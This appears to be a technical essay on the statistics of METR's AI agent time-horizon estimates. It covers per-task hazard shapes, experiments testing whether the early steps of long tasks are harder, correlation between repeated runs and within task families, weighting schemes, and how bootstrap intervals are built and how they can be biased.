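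METR's tasks differ in difficulty at a given length, according to Moss's estimate in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Ord raised the possibility of such a mixture of difficulties in a 2025 footnote, but the 2026 post does not discuss it.

With a suitable spread of hazards, the mixture reproduces METR's curve exactly. If the tasks' hazards $\lambda$ have an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$, the average success rate is

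$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-h\lambda}\, d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

which is the logistic fit with a slope of 1.

Zhao shows that other spreads do the same for every slope below 1, and that the hazard within each task need not be constant either. Suppose the hazard within every task follows a Weibull curve of shape $k$, multiplied by a factor for the task's difficulty whose distribution doesn't depend on task length. METR's curve with slope $\beta$ can then arise if and only if $k \ge \beta$. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling hazard ($k = 0.8$), a constant one ($k = 1$) and a steeply rising one ($k = 2$). All three give the same curve, so more tasks or better timing would not help to choose between them.

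In this model, the hazard cannot fall if the slope is exactly 1, and it must rise if the slope is above 1. The slope is at most 1 whenever the published 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its hazard could be falling, constant or rising.

The same limit applies to Hamilton's fits. A fitted $\kappa$ of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a $\kappa$ of 0.53.

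### Two runs of the same task

Repeated runs provide information that a single success curve doesn't. If an agent's chance of success on a task is $p$, two independent runs both succeed with probability $p^2$. Squaring the probability is equivalent to doubling the task's total hazard. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length also doubles its total hazard, so two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task.

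The two-group example confirms this. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 71% of the time if the task is easy and 0.4% if it is hard. The average is 36%, the same as for single runs at two hours. If the hazard rose during a task, a smaller increase in length would double the total hazard. In general, the length must grow by a factor of $2^{1/k}$, which is 1.4 for $k = 2$ and 4 for $k = 0.5$.

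The comparison's weak point is that it uses different tasks for the two lengths, so it has to assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. If longer tasks are harder from the start, agents fail them more often than the extra length alone would explain. The task length that matches the two-run success rate is then less than two hours, and the hazard seems to rise even if it is constant.

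METR's data record only whether a run succeeded in the end, and Zhao proves that such data can't reveal a violation of this kind. As long as success falls with task length, a single survival curve can pass through the success rates, as if every task were the beginning of the next longer one. To test the assumption, an experimenter has to check runs at a fixed point partway through, ideally on short and long versions of the same task.

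### Testing the first steps of long tasks

Zhao did this in four preregistered experiments on two openly available AI systems. The task is a chain of small calculations. The system gets a starting number and two lists, and repeatedly multiplies by a number from the first list and adds a number from the second. The first half of each long task is identical to the short task, and a program can check every step. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs at each length.

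| Experiment | Steps compared | Drop in success on those steps in the longer task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pilot | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Qwen3-8B, replication, same settings | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Qwen3-8B, replication, recommended settings | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
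| Qwen3-8B, search for causes | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| gpt-oss-20b | First 48, in tasks of 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption failed every time. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those steps were the whole task, but only 573 of 800 did when 24 more steps followed. Zhao fixed the plans and the analysis code before seeing the results but did not deposit them in an outside registry.

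Most of the drop on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists. Lengthening the lists while keeping the request at 24 steps lowered the score by 11.5 points, and asking for more steps from the same lists lowered it by about one point, which could be chance. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more steps also made a clear difference. Some of gpt-oss-20b's failures in the long version were runs without a readable answer, but the drop is still at least 22.8 points if all of those runs count as correct.

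These experiments also measured how the hazard changed within a run, which doesn't require the prefix assumption. If the average hazard hadn't risen, the probability of getting all 48 steps right would have been at least the square of the probability of getting the first 24 right. On Qwen3-8B it was 50 to 63 percentage points below that square, so the hazard rose in at least some of the chains.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar decline on another simple task, keeping a running sum of numbers looked up in a table. Accuracy fell as the run went on, even when the record of earlier steps was free of errors, which means that the hazard of a first mistake rises. Accuracy fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record, except in systems that reason before answering. This further drop can't raise the hazard of a first mistake,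 because it occurs only in runs that already contain one.

Larger systems also lose accuracy on work they can otherwise manage. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 science questions that it had answered correctly all three times it was asked. With ten of them in one prompt, its accuracy fell by about seven points. They attribute such losses to systems reasoning less about each question when there are more of them. That doesn't seem to explain the loss on Zhao's chains, where Qwen3-8B wrote more text per step in the longer version.

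None of these tasks resembles METR's, in which an agent works on a computer and can fix its mistakes. Still, a long software task may well begin with longer instructions or a larger codebase than a short one, which would violate the assumption in the same direction. Nobody has tested this on METR's tasks.

### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao also applied the two-run comparison to METR's data, assuming that runs are independent, the success curve is logistic and the spread of difficulty doesn't change with task length. For GPT-5 in TH1.1, Zhao estimated that two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed about as often as one run of a task about 1.4 times as long (1 hour 23 minutes). The 95% interval for this factor was 1.2 to 1.7, below the 2 that a constant hazard implies.

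Zhao looked at agents with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. The interval was below 2 for all five of them in TH1.0 and for nine of the ten in TH1.1. When only tasks that people had completed in timed attempts were included, the counts dropped to three of five and none of ten. An interval entirely above 2 would have indicated a falling hazard, but no agent had one in any of the main analyses.

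So the repeated runs don't support Ord's revised view. They don't establish a rising hazard either, because the result would be the same if longer tasks had harder beginnings, and the TH1.1 result depends on which human times the analysis includes.

### The survival curve as a description

Exponential and Weibull curves can still describe how success varies between tasks of different lengths. The half-life is convenient because it needs only one number, but it overestimates the newest agents' success on short tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, a half-life of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of almost four hours, while METR's fit gives 1 hour 10 minutes.

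The Weibull curve avoids this problem, and in METR's March comparison it predicted held-out results about as well as most of the logistic versions. The two curves differ at high success rates. In one of Ord's examples, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, according to METR's January note.

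In such a description, the "hazard" is the relative drop in success from tasks of one length to slightly longer tasks. A user can't infer from it whether an agent that has worked correctly for four hours is now less likely to fail, or whether splitting a long job would help. Splitting did help on Zhao's chains, where Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to that of a short task when it received the second half as a new task with the correct intermediate number. In practice, someone would first have to verify that number.

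## Dependence between related tasks and repeated runs, and how tasks are weighted

Two runs of the same task tend to end the same way, but METR's fit treats each run's result as independent of every other result, given the agent's horizon and slope and the task's human time. Psychometricians call this assumption local independence. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) explains that in an exam, it means a student's answers to two questions are related only through the student's ability.

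Let $Y_{ijr}$ be 1 if agent $j$ succeeds in run $r$ of task $i$, and 0 if it fails. Under local independence, the probability of all the agent's results together is

$$\prod_i\prod_r P_{ij}^{Y_{ijr}}(1-P_{ij})^{1-Y_{ijr}}$$

The logarithm of this product is METR's log-likelihood, apart from the weights. METR's data violate the independence assumption, because repeated runs of the same task and results on tasks from the same family agree more often than they would if they were independent.

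### Runs that all end the same way

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent runs, all the runs have the same result with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For eight runs, this is 0.8% when $p$ is 50%, 17% when it is 80%, and 92% when it is 99%. Many tasks are far from any given agent's horizon, so even independent runs would often be unanimous. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the runs would be unanimous for about 60% of agent-task pairs if the shared-slope fit were right and the runs were independent. The actual share is 83%.

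The gap is widest near the horizon, where METR's GPT-5 agent either succeeds on every run or fails on every run for about two thirds of the tasks. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, the runs would all agree on fewer than one task in 100.

To measure the dependence, let $p_{ij}$ be the agent's chance of success on task $i$ itself, and $P$ its average chance on tasks of that length. Two runs of the task both succeed with probability $p_{ij}^2$. Averaged over tasks of that length, this is $P^2$ plus the variance of $p_{ij}$, so the correlation between two runs is

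$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_{ij})}{P(1-P)}$$

Among tasks of a given length, the correlation $r$ between two runs on the same task is 0 if the agent has the same chance of passing every task, and 1 if it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. For an agent that always passes a third of the tasks, always fails a third and has a 50% chance on the rest, $r$ is 2/3. Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 in TH1.1 imply that $r$ is about 0.75 at the 50% horizon, since two runs on the same task both succeed about 44% of the time, compared with 25% if runs were independent.

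### What eight runs are worth

Suppose an analyst wants to know an agent's average success rate on tasks of some length, and has $n$ runs of one such task. Each result has variance $v$, and each pair of results has covariance $rv$. The sum of the results has $n$ variance terms and $n(n-1)$ covariance terms, so the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{nv + n(n-1)rv}{n^2} = \frac{v}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$$

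The mean of $m$ independent runs would have a variance of $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of runs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Correlation $r$ | 6 runs | 8 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

At a correlation of 0.5, eight runs on a task give about as much information as 1.8 independent runs, and no number of runs gives more than two independent runs would. METR therefore lost very little by going from eight runs per task to six. It would learn far more by running the agent on another task of the same length. However, all eight runs count in full towards an estimate of how often the agent passes that particular task.

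The table also supports METR's decision to fit success rates, which gives a task with eight runs no more influence than a task with two. If runs were independent, the task with eight runs should count four times as much. At a correlation of 0.75, it should count only about 12% more, so weighting the two tasks equally is much more accurate than weighting them by number of runs.

### Four successes in a row

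A 50% horizon doesn't distinguish an agent that always passes half of the tasks from one that passes every task half of the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticizes METR's measure for leaving out this variation between runs. It points to an alternative, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at a task. This measure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts there and had a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, that chance would have been 2%.

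Variation between tasks always works in this direction. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), Tran-Truong and Le show that the average of $p_{ij}^k$ is at least as large as the $k$th power of the average $p_{ij}$. The same variation makes retries less useful. The agent with a third of its tasks in each group illustrates both effects:

| Outcome of four attempts | Actual chance | If every task had a 50% chance |
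|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 35% | 6% |
| At least one succeeds | 65% | 94% |

If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the usual estimate of its chance of succeeding $k$ times in a row is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, the estimated chance of four successes in a row is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, which is too high on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the estimate assumes exchangeable runs, which requires that earlier attempts leave nothing behind that could affect later ones.

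Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao reports, used METR's runs to fit curves for an agent's chance of succeeding four times in a row. The human completion time at which that chance is 50% was, on average, 2.33 times shorter than the agent's ordinary horizon in TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter in TH1.1.

The ratio would be much larger if runs were independent and tasks were equally hard. An agent would then have a 50% chance of four successes in a row when its chance of a single success was $0.5^{1/4}$, or 84%. For a slope of 0.86, the 84% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon. If the agent always passed or always failed each task, the 50% horizon would be the same for four successes in a row as for a single success. An agent with a two-hour horizon can therefore expect four successes in a row on about half of the tasks that take people 51 minutes, compared with 17 minutes if runs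 were independent.

The ratio does reflect a gap in reliability, as Merlet Echavarría interprets it, but the gap is smaller than the success curve would suggest if the outcome of every task were a coin toss. Much of the failure near the horizon comes from tasks that the agent fails consistently.

### Correlation once the difficulty is known

Repeated runs of a task can have similar outcomes for several reasons, which require different remedies. One reason is residual difficulty. If a task is unusually hard for its length, agents in general will fail it repeatedly. If this were the only reason, the runs would be independent once the task's difficulty was known.

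An agent can also be unusually good or bad at a particular task compared with other agents of the same ability. For example, it may know an obscure software library or always misread one instruction. Its repeated runs on that task are then correlated, even after accounting for how hard the task is for agents in general.

The two sources combine in a simple way. Let $r_d$ be the correlation that differences in difficulty produce among tasks of one length, and $\rho$ the correlation that remains once the difficulty is known. The total correlation is then

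$$r = r_d + \rho(1-r_d)$$

In the earlier example of residual difficulty, the slope and the standard deviation were both 1.5, which gives an $r_d$ of about 0.44 at the 50% horizon. To reach a total of 0.75, as for GPT-5, $\rho$ would have to be about 0.55. Even a large spread in difficulty can therefore leave a lot of agreement unexplained.

Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 represents this remaining correlation with a beta-binomial distribution. If the agent's ability and the task's difficulty predict a success rate of $\tilde p_{ij}$, the model draws the agent's actual rate on that task from a beta distribution:

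$$p_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\tilde p_{ij}\varphi,\ (1-\tilde p_{ij})\varphi\big), \qquad \varphi = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

Each run then succeeds independently with this probability. The beta distribution has mean $\tilde p_{ij}$ and variance $\rho\,\tilde p_{ij}(1-\tilde p_{ij})$, so any two runs of the same agent on the same task have a correlation of $\rho$. With a predicted rate of 50% and a $\rho$ of 0.5, eight runs all succeed or all fail 39% of the time, compared with 0.8% for independent runs. All agents share one $\rho$, which the model estimates from the data. A positive $\rho$ gives each run less weight in agent-task pairs with many runs, much as using the effective number of runs would.

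In METR's March note, Barry also tried a beta-binomial version of the success curve, but fixed the correlation at 0.1 instead of estimating it. That version has no term for a task's difficulty, so the correlation must account for all the agreement between runs at a given length. A value of 0.1 is almost certainly too low, because it implies that eight runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail on fewer than one in 20 tasks near the horizon.

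### Runs made at the same time

The beta-binomial model still assumes that an agent has the same chance of success in every run of a task and that, given that chance, the runs are independent. Runs that METR launches together could violate this assumption if they all hit the same network failure or if the agent produces nearly the same text each time.

Zhao tested for this with the start times that METR records for HCAST and RE-Bench runs. A gap of more than an hour between starts marked a new batch. If runs from different batches are independent, two such runs both succeed with probability $p^2$. With an extra correlation of $\rho_b$ inside batches, two runs from the same batch both succeed with probability $p^2 + \rho_b\,p(1-p)$. Zhao subtracted the different-batch rate of joint success from the same-batch rate, averaged over tasks that had both kinds of pair, and divided by the average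 of $p(1-p)$ to estimate $\rho_b$.

| Runs compared | Extra correlation within batches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TH1.0, all agents | 0.01 | −0.11 to 0.12 |
| TH1.1, all agents | −0.04 | −0.18 to 0.09 |
| TH1.0, leading agents | 0.17 | −0.43 to 0.82 |
| TH1.1, leading agents | −0.11 | −0.35 to 0.07 |

None of these estimates differs significantly from zero, but the test could easily miss a modest effect. When Zhao simulated data with an extra correlation of 0.1, the test detected it only 5% to 13% of the time. Such an effect is hard to detect because it raises the chance that both runs succeed only from 25% to 27.5% when $p$ is 50%, and tasks that an agent always passes or always fails provide no information about the correlation. The results make a large batch effect across all agents unlikely, but they rule out almost nothing for the leading agents in TH1.0.

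A batch effect would matter most for the pass-four horizon. Four runs launched together would agree more often than four runs on different days, so the measured horizon would be longer than the one a user would see in practice.

### Why families are correlated

Tasks in a family usually share a setting, most of the skills they require and a scoring program, so an error in that program could affect all of them. METR's families contain one to 20 tasks each.

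Psychometricians look for related questions with Q3, the correlation between two questions' residuals across all pupils, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. Analysts often examine pairs whose Q3 is more than 0.2 from the average. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* found two such pairs in its survey, at 0.24 and −0.23, and kept all four questions because they tested different ideas.

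Ordinary AI benchmarks pass this check fairly well. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), about 1% of question pairs exceeded 0.2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.2% did on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These pairs probably share templates or topics. METR's suite should have more such pairs, because it includes close variants by design. But with only 26 AI systems, about a third of unrelated pairs would fall outside ±0.2 by chance.

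*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a formal test for the same problem. Its model assumes that a hidden continuous score determines each success or failure and, normally, that the errors in these scores are uncorrelated between questions. The test estimates how much the fit would improve if the errors for a given pair of questions could be correlated. This test would also need more agents than METR has.

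### Family effects and testlets

Nguyen and Fithian don't need to find the related pairs, because METR's family labels already identify them. In Model 2, the part of a task's residual difficulty that its family shares has variance $\tau^2$, and the part specific to the task has variance $\sigma^2$. The residual difficulties of two tasks of similar length in the same family then have a correlation of

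$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If 16 crosswords are all easier than their human completion times predict, the model can account for this with one effect shared by all crosswords instead of 16 separate task effects.

Exams have a similar problem when several questions refer to one reading passage. Psychometricians call such a group a testlet. In 1999 Eric Bradlow, Howard Wainer and Xiaohui Wang proposed a model for testlets that, with one change of sign, is

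$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i + \gamma_{jF(i)})\big)$$

Here $F(i)$ is the testlet that contains question $i$, and $\gamma_{jF(i)}$ is how much better pupil $j$ does on that testlet than the pupil's overall ability predicts. For example, a pupil who knows a lot about whales does better on all the questions about a passage on whales.

This differs from the family effect in Model 2, which makes a family harder or easier for every agent. An ordinary exam model doesn't need such an effect, because it estimates each question's difficulty from the answers. METR's fit bases difficulty on human completion time instead, so both a family's general difficulty and an agent's special skill at it produce dependence. Model 2 accounts for the general difficulty but not the special skill, so once the difficulties are known, it treats an agent's results on two crosswords as independent, even if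 that agent is unusually good at crosswords. Adding a testlet term would fix this, but with 79 families and 26 systems, many of the individual effects would be estimated from very little data.

### Three ways to weight a family

METR's remedy is to weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of $n$ tasks has a total weight of $n/\sqrt{n}$, or $\sqrt{n}$. The table compares this with weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally. Each number is the family's total weight, where a task that is alone in its family counts as 1.

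| Tasks in the family | Equal-task | Square-root | Equal-family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose a suite has 24 one-hour tasks, of which 16 are crosswords and each of the other eight is the only task in its family. An agent succeeds in 90% of its runs on the crosswords and 40% on the rest. Its average success rate is 73% with equal-task weights, 57% with square-root weights and 46% with equal-family weights, so its horizon is above one hour under the first two weightings and below one hour under the third.

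All of these averages are valid. Nguyen and Fithian explain that choosing the weights means choosing which prediction problems to average over. Equal-task weights correspond to predicting the result on a task drawn at random from the suite, and equal-family weights to predicting it on a task from a family drawn at random. Model 2 doesn't use the square-root weights in its fit, and its success curves estimate how an agent would do on a new task from a new family.

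Equal-task weights make sense if the number of variants in a family reflects how common that kind of work is, but it probably doesn't, because some tasks are easier to vary than others. Equal-family weights avoid this problem but depend on where METR draws the line between families. Splitting the 16 crosswords into two families of eight would double their total weight under equal-family weights, raise it by 41% (from 4 to about 5.7) under square-root weights, and leave it unchanged under equal-task weights. For predicting success in a particular job, it would be better to weight tasks by how often they occur in that job, but the suite doesn't contain the data needed to do this.

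### Where the square root comes from

Nguyen and Fithian call the square-root weighting a heuristic. One can try to derive it from the effective-number formula. If all families had the same expected success rate at a given length, the most precise average would weight each family by the amount of independent information it contains. With a correlation of $s$ between tasks in the same family, that is

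$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)s}$$

This gives equal-task weights when $s$ is 0 and equal-family weights when $s$ is 1. It gives the square root only when

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}+1}$$

which is 0.33 for a family of four and 0.2 for a family of 16. No single correlation produces the square root for families of every size. With $s$ fixed at 0.25, families of four and 16 should count as 2.3 and 3.4 tasks, not far from METR's 2 and 4. The square root is therefore a compromise that comes close to the most precise weights if the correlation within families is moderate.

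The choice of weights makes little difference to METR's horizons. Barry found that dropping the family weights changes the horizons by less than 10%, which is small compared with the 95% intervals. Kwa and colleagues found that the long-run trend is similar with or without these weights. The weights matter only if an agent does systematically better or worse on large families than on other tasks of the same length, and these differences seem mostly to cancel out. However, Barry compared the square-root weights with equal-task weights and did not test equal-family weights.

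Results that depend on finer details can be more sensitive to how tasks are weighted. With square-root weights, Zhao's comparison of pairs of runs in TH1.1 gave evidence against a constant or falling hazard for nine of the ten leading agents, but equal-task weights reduced that to six.

### Why the curve can be right and its standard error wrong

Nguyen and Fithian write that the independence assumption is "certainly wrong" but that the success curves need not be. The reason is visible in the equations that METR's best-fitting horizon and slope satisfy:

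$$\sum_i w_i(S_{ij}-P_{ij}) = 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i\log t_i\,(S_{ij}-P_{ij}) = 0$$

Both equations are sums in which no success rate $S_{ij}$ is multiplied by another task's rate, so their expected values depend only on the average success rate at each length, even when results are correlated. If the curve has the right shape, both equations hold on average at the true horizon and slope, and the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows. With a limited number of families, a large family that happens to suit an agent can still raise that agent's estimated horizon.

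Models that learn difficulties and slopes from the results are more easily distorted by dependence between related tasks. In a two-parameter model, results on close variants of a task predict one another well, which can make those variants look more informative about ability than they are.

Standard errors do depend on the correlations. Consider a family of three tasks of the same length with eight runs each. Let the correlation be 0.75 between runs of the same task and, for illustration, 0.2 between runs of different tasks in the family. Each run is then correlated with seven others at 0.75 and with 16 at 0.2, so the variance of the family's average success rate is

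$$1 + 7\times 0.75 + 16\times 0.2 = 9.45$$

times what it would be with 24 independent runs. The 24 runs are worth about 2.5, and a textbook standard error that treats them all as independent is too small by a factor of about three. Fitting success rates and weighting families changes how much each result counts, but neither corrects the textbook formula. METR instead gets its intervals by resampling whole families, along with the tasks and runs inside them.

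## Bootstrap intervals

This kind of resampling is called the bootstrap, and the statistician Bradley Efron introduced it in 1979. It estimates how much a result would change if someone collected the data again. METR can't build thousands of new task suites, so it simulates them by drawing tasks at random from the suite it has, with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all.

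Suppose an agent's success rates on five one-hour tasks are 0%, 20%, 50%, 90% and 100%, with a mean of 52%. A bootstrap draw of five tasks, with replacement, might contain the second task twice, the third once and the fifth twice, with a mean of 58%. Another might contain the first task twice and the next three once each, with a mean of 32%. After thousands of draws, the range spanned by the middle 95% of these means is a 95% interval.

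Drawing single tasks would treat 16 crosswords as 16 separate pieces of evidence. METR therefore draws at three levels. For a suite of 79 families, the procedure is:

1. Draw 79 families with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw as many tasks as the family contains, again with replacement.
3. For each drawn task, draw as many runs as the agent made on it, and compute the success rate.
4. Recompute the family weights for the new set of tasks.
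5. Refit the success curve and record the horizon.
6. Repeat all this many times, sort the horizons, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 draws, so their intervals run from about the 250th smallest horizon to the 9,750th. Reproducing METR's results takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the intervals. In its January note, METR gives the number of fits as one reason for not using a more elaborate curve.

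In the fourth step, a family drawn twice should count as two families, with twice the weight of one. Counting the two copies as one family of double size would give them only 1.4 times the weight, and the imitation suites would differ too little from one another.

### The imagined pool of tasks

The interval shows how different the horizon might have been if METR had built another suite in the same way. This treats the 79 families as a random sample from a large pool of families that METR could have written.

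According to the January note, METR mostly writes tasks that AI systems can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, so its tasks aren't a random sample. The bootstrap interval reflects chance variation in which tasks this process produced. If the process tends to produce tasks that are unusually easy or hard for agents, every resampled suite has the same bias, and the interval doesn't show it.

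### Does drawing at every level exaggerate the spread?

Zhao resamples only families, 1,000 times, and keeps all the tasks and runs inside each one. METR's method also resamples the tasks and runs, which counts their random variation twice, because a family's results already reflect the particular tasks and runs in it.

To see how much this matters, take $m$ families with $n$ tasks each and $R$ runs per task, all of one length. Let $V_F$, $V_T$ and $V_R$ be the variances between families, between tasks in a family, and between runs of a task. The variance of the agent's average success rate is

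$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_F+\frac{V_T}{n}+\frac{V_R}{nR}\right)$$

Drawing only families reproduces this almost exactly (on average it is too small by a factor of $(m-1)/m$, or 78/79). Drawing at all three levels gives approximately

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_F+\frac{V_T}{n}\Big[1+\frac{n-1}{n}\Big]+\frac{V_R}{nR}\Big[1+\frac{n-1}{n}+\frac{R-1}{R}\Big]\right)$$

When there are many tasks per family and many runs per task, the bootstrap counts the variation between tasks almost twice and the variation between runs almost three times.

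The family of three tasks with eight runs each, used earlier to show the effect of correlation, had correlations of 0.75 between runs of a task and 0.2 between tasks. With a total variance of 1, $V_F$ is then 0.2, $V_T$ is 0.55 and $V_R$ is 0.25. For a suite made up of such families, each one contributes:

| Source of variation | Families only | All three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.200 | 0.200 |
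| Tasks | 0.183 | 0.306 |
| Runs | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Total | 0.394 | 0.532 |

The three-level variance is 35% too large, which makes the interval about 16% too wide. The excess is 2% if every family has one task and 7% if every family has 16. It grows as tasks within a family become less correlated, and with no correlation the interval for families of three tasks would be 30% too wide.

This is a known property of nested resampling. In their 1997 textbook *Bootstrap Methods and Their Application*, Anthony Davison and David Hinkley compare the two strategies for grouped data and find that keeping each drawn group intact comes closer to the true variance.

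The excess is modest, though, and resampling only families can make the intervals too narrow. In Zhao's simulations, 95% intervals from the family bootstrap contained the true value 88% to 95% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the simulations concerned the shape of the hazard, not the horizon, and there were only 40 for each setting. But it suggests that METR's extra width may partly correct for intervals that would otherwise be too narrow.

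Nguyen and Fithian also treat the family as the unit, but they don't resample. They compute cluster-robust intervals by adding up the results within each family and calculating a standard error from how much the 79 totals vary. They use these intervals to compare the prediction scores of their statistical models, not to put error bars on horizons. A standard interval of this kind for a log horizon would extend by the same factor above and below the horizon estimate, but the uncertainty for the strongest agents isn't symmetric in this way.

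### Published intervals

Error bars on METR's horizons have historically been a factor of about two in each direction. For one GPT-4 version with a horizon of 8.5 minutes, the lower end was just above 3.6 minutes, which fits that description. The intervals for three stronger agents are:

| Agent | Task set | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1.0 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
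| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |

Each end of the bootstrap interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a factor of 2.2 from the estimated time horizon. For Opus 4.6, the lower end is a factor of 2.3 below the estimate, but the upper end is a factor of 5.5 above it. That upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Cotra says the interval is wide because the suite has few very long tasks and agents now pass most of the suite.

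The upper side stretches more because a lucky draw of long tasks changes the curve in two ways. It raises the predicted success rate on long tasks and also flattens the slope, so the curve takes longer to fall to 50%. An unlucky draw makes the curve steeper, which limits how far the horizon can drop. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks in every draw, while its success rate on 16-hour tasks varies. A logistic curve through both points gives:

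| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7 h 24 min |
| 40% | 10 h 23 min |
| 50% | 16 h |
| 60% | 30 h |
| 70% | 91 h |

The invented agent's horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.2 if its success rate is 20 percentage points lower, but grows by a factor of 5.7 if the rate is 20 points higher. This range is about as lopsided as the real interval for Opus 4.6.

The upper end of the interval can depend on very few task families. Each bootstrap draw leaves out any given family about 37% of the time. If all of an agent's failures on long tasks came from three families, about 5% of the draws would contain none of those families. METR cuts off only the top 2.5% of draws, half as many, so the upper end would come from a draw in which the agent never failed a long task.

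### Draws with no finite answer

Some bootstrap draws have no best-fitting slope. If an agent passes every drawn task up to some length and fails every longer one, which statisticians call separation, the likelihood keeps improving as the slope gets steeper. The 50% horizon must then lie between the longest success and the shortest failure, but the data don't determine where. METR's code still returns a finite slope, but only because part of the old regularization penalty remains.

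For strong agents, the more serious case is a bootstrap sample in which success doesn't fall with task length. The fitted curve then either never drops below 50% or rises with task length, in which case the point where it crosses 50% can't be interpreted as a time horizon.

Zhao checks every draw for separation, failed convergence and wrong slopes, and excludes an interval if more than 5% of its draws fail. This excluded every GPT-2 interval in TH1.0, where the model's runs cover only the five SWAA families. Resampling five families with replacement can give only 126 combinations, so even intervals that passed would have provided little information about other tasks.

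Discarding failed draws lowers the upper end of the interval if they are the draws in which a strong agent did best on long tasks. It would be better to treat such draws as infinite horizons and rank them above all the others. This works because percentiles depend only on the order of the draws. If more than 2.5% of the draws are infinite, the interval has no upper end, which is the right result when the tasks are too easy to establish an upper limit on the agent's horizon.

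### Errors that agents share

Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so a bootstrap sample with many hard tasks lowers every agent's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe the errors as highly correlated between agents, and so are more confident in the trend than in any single horizon.

Shared errors mostly cancel when one compares two agents on the same tasks. Here are five invented draws for agents E and F:

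| Draw | E's horizon | F's horizon | F's divided by E's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 h | 1 h 36 min | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 h 30 min | 2 h 6 min | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2 h | 3 h | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 h | 4 h 12 min | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4 h | 6 h 24 min | 1.6 |

E's horizons range from 1 to 4 hours and F's from 1 hour 36 minutes to 6 hours 24 minutes. The ranges overlap a lot, but F's horizon is longer than E's in every draw, by a factor of at least 1.4.

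A proper comparison therefore uses the same families and tasks for both agents in each draw, refits both curves, and takes percentiles of the ratio between the two horizons. The runs can be drawn separately because the random variation in one agent's runs is independent of the other's. METR's published intervals can't replace this calculation because, according to Barry's March note for METR, METR resamples separately for each agent, which loses the correlation between their estimates. But METR publishes its code and run data, so anyone can repeat the draws jointly.

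How much pairing helps depends on the correlation $r$ between the two agents' errors. If both log horizons have roughly normal errors and both intervals extend a factor of two each way, the 95% interval for the ratio extends each way by a factor of

$$2^{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

One horizon must exceed the other by a factor of more than 2.7 for the difference to be clear if their errors are unrelated, or more than 1.55 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The two intervals stop overlapping only at a factor of 4, so requiring no overlap is too strict even for unrelated errors.

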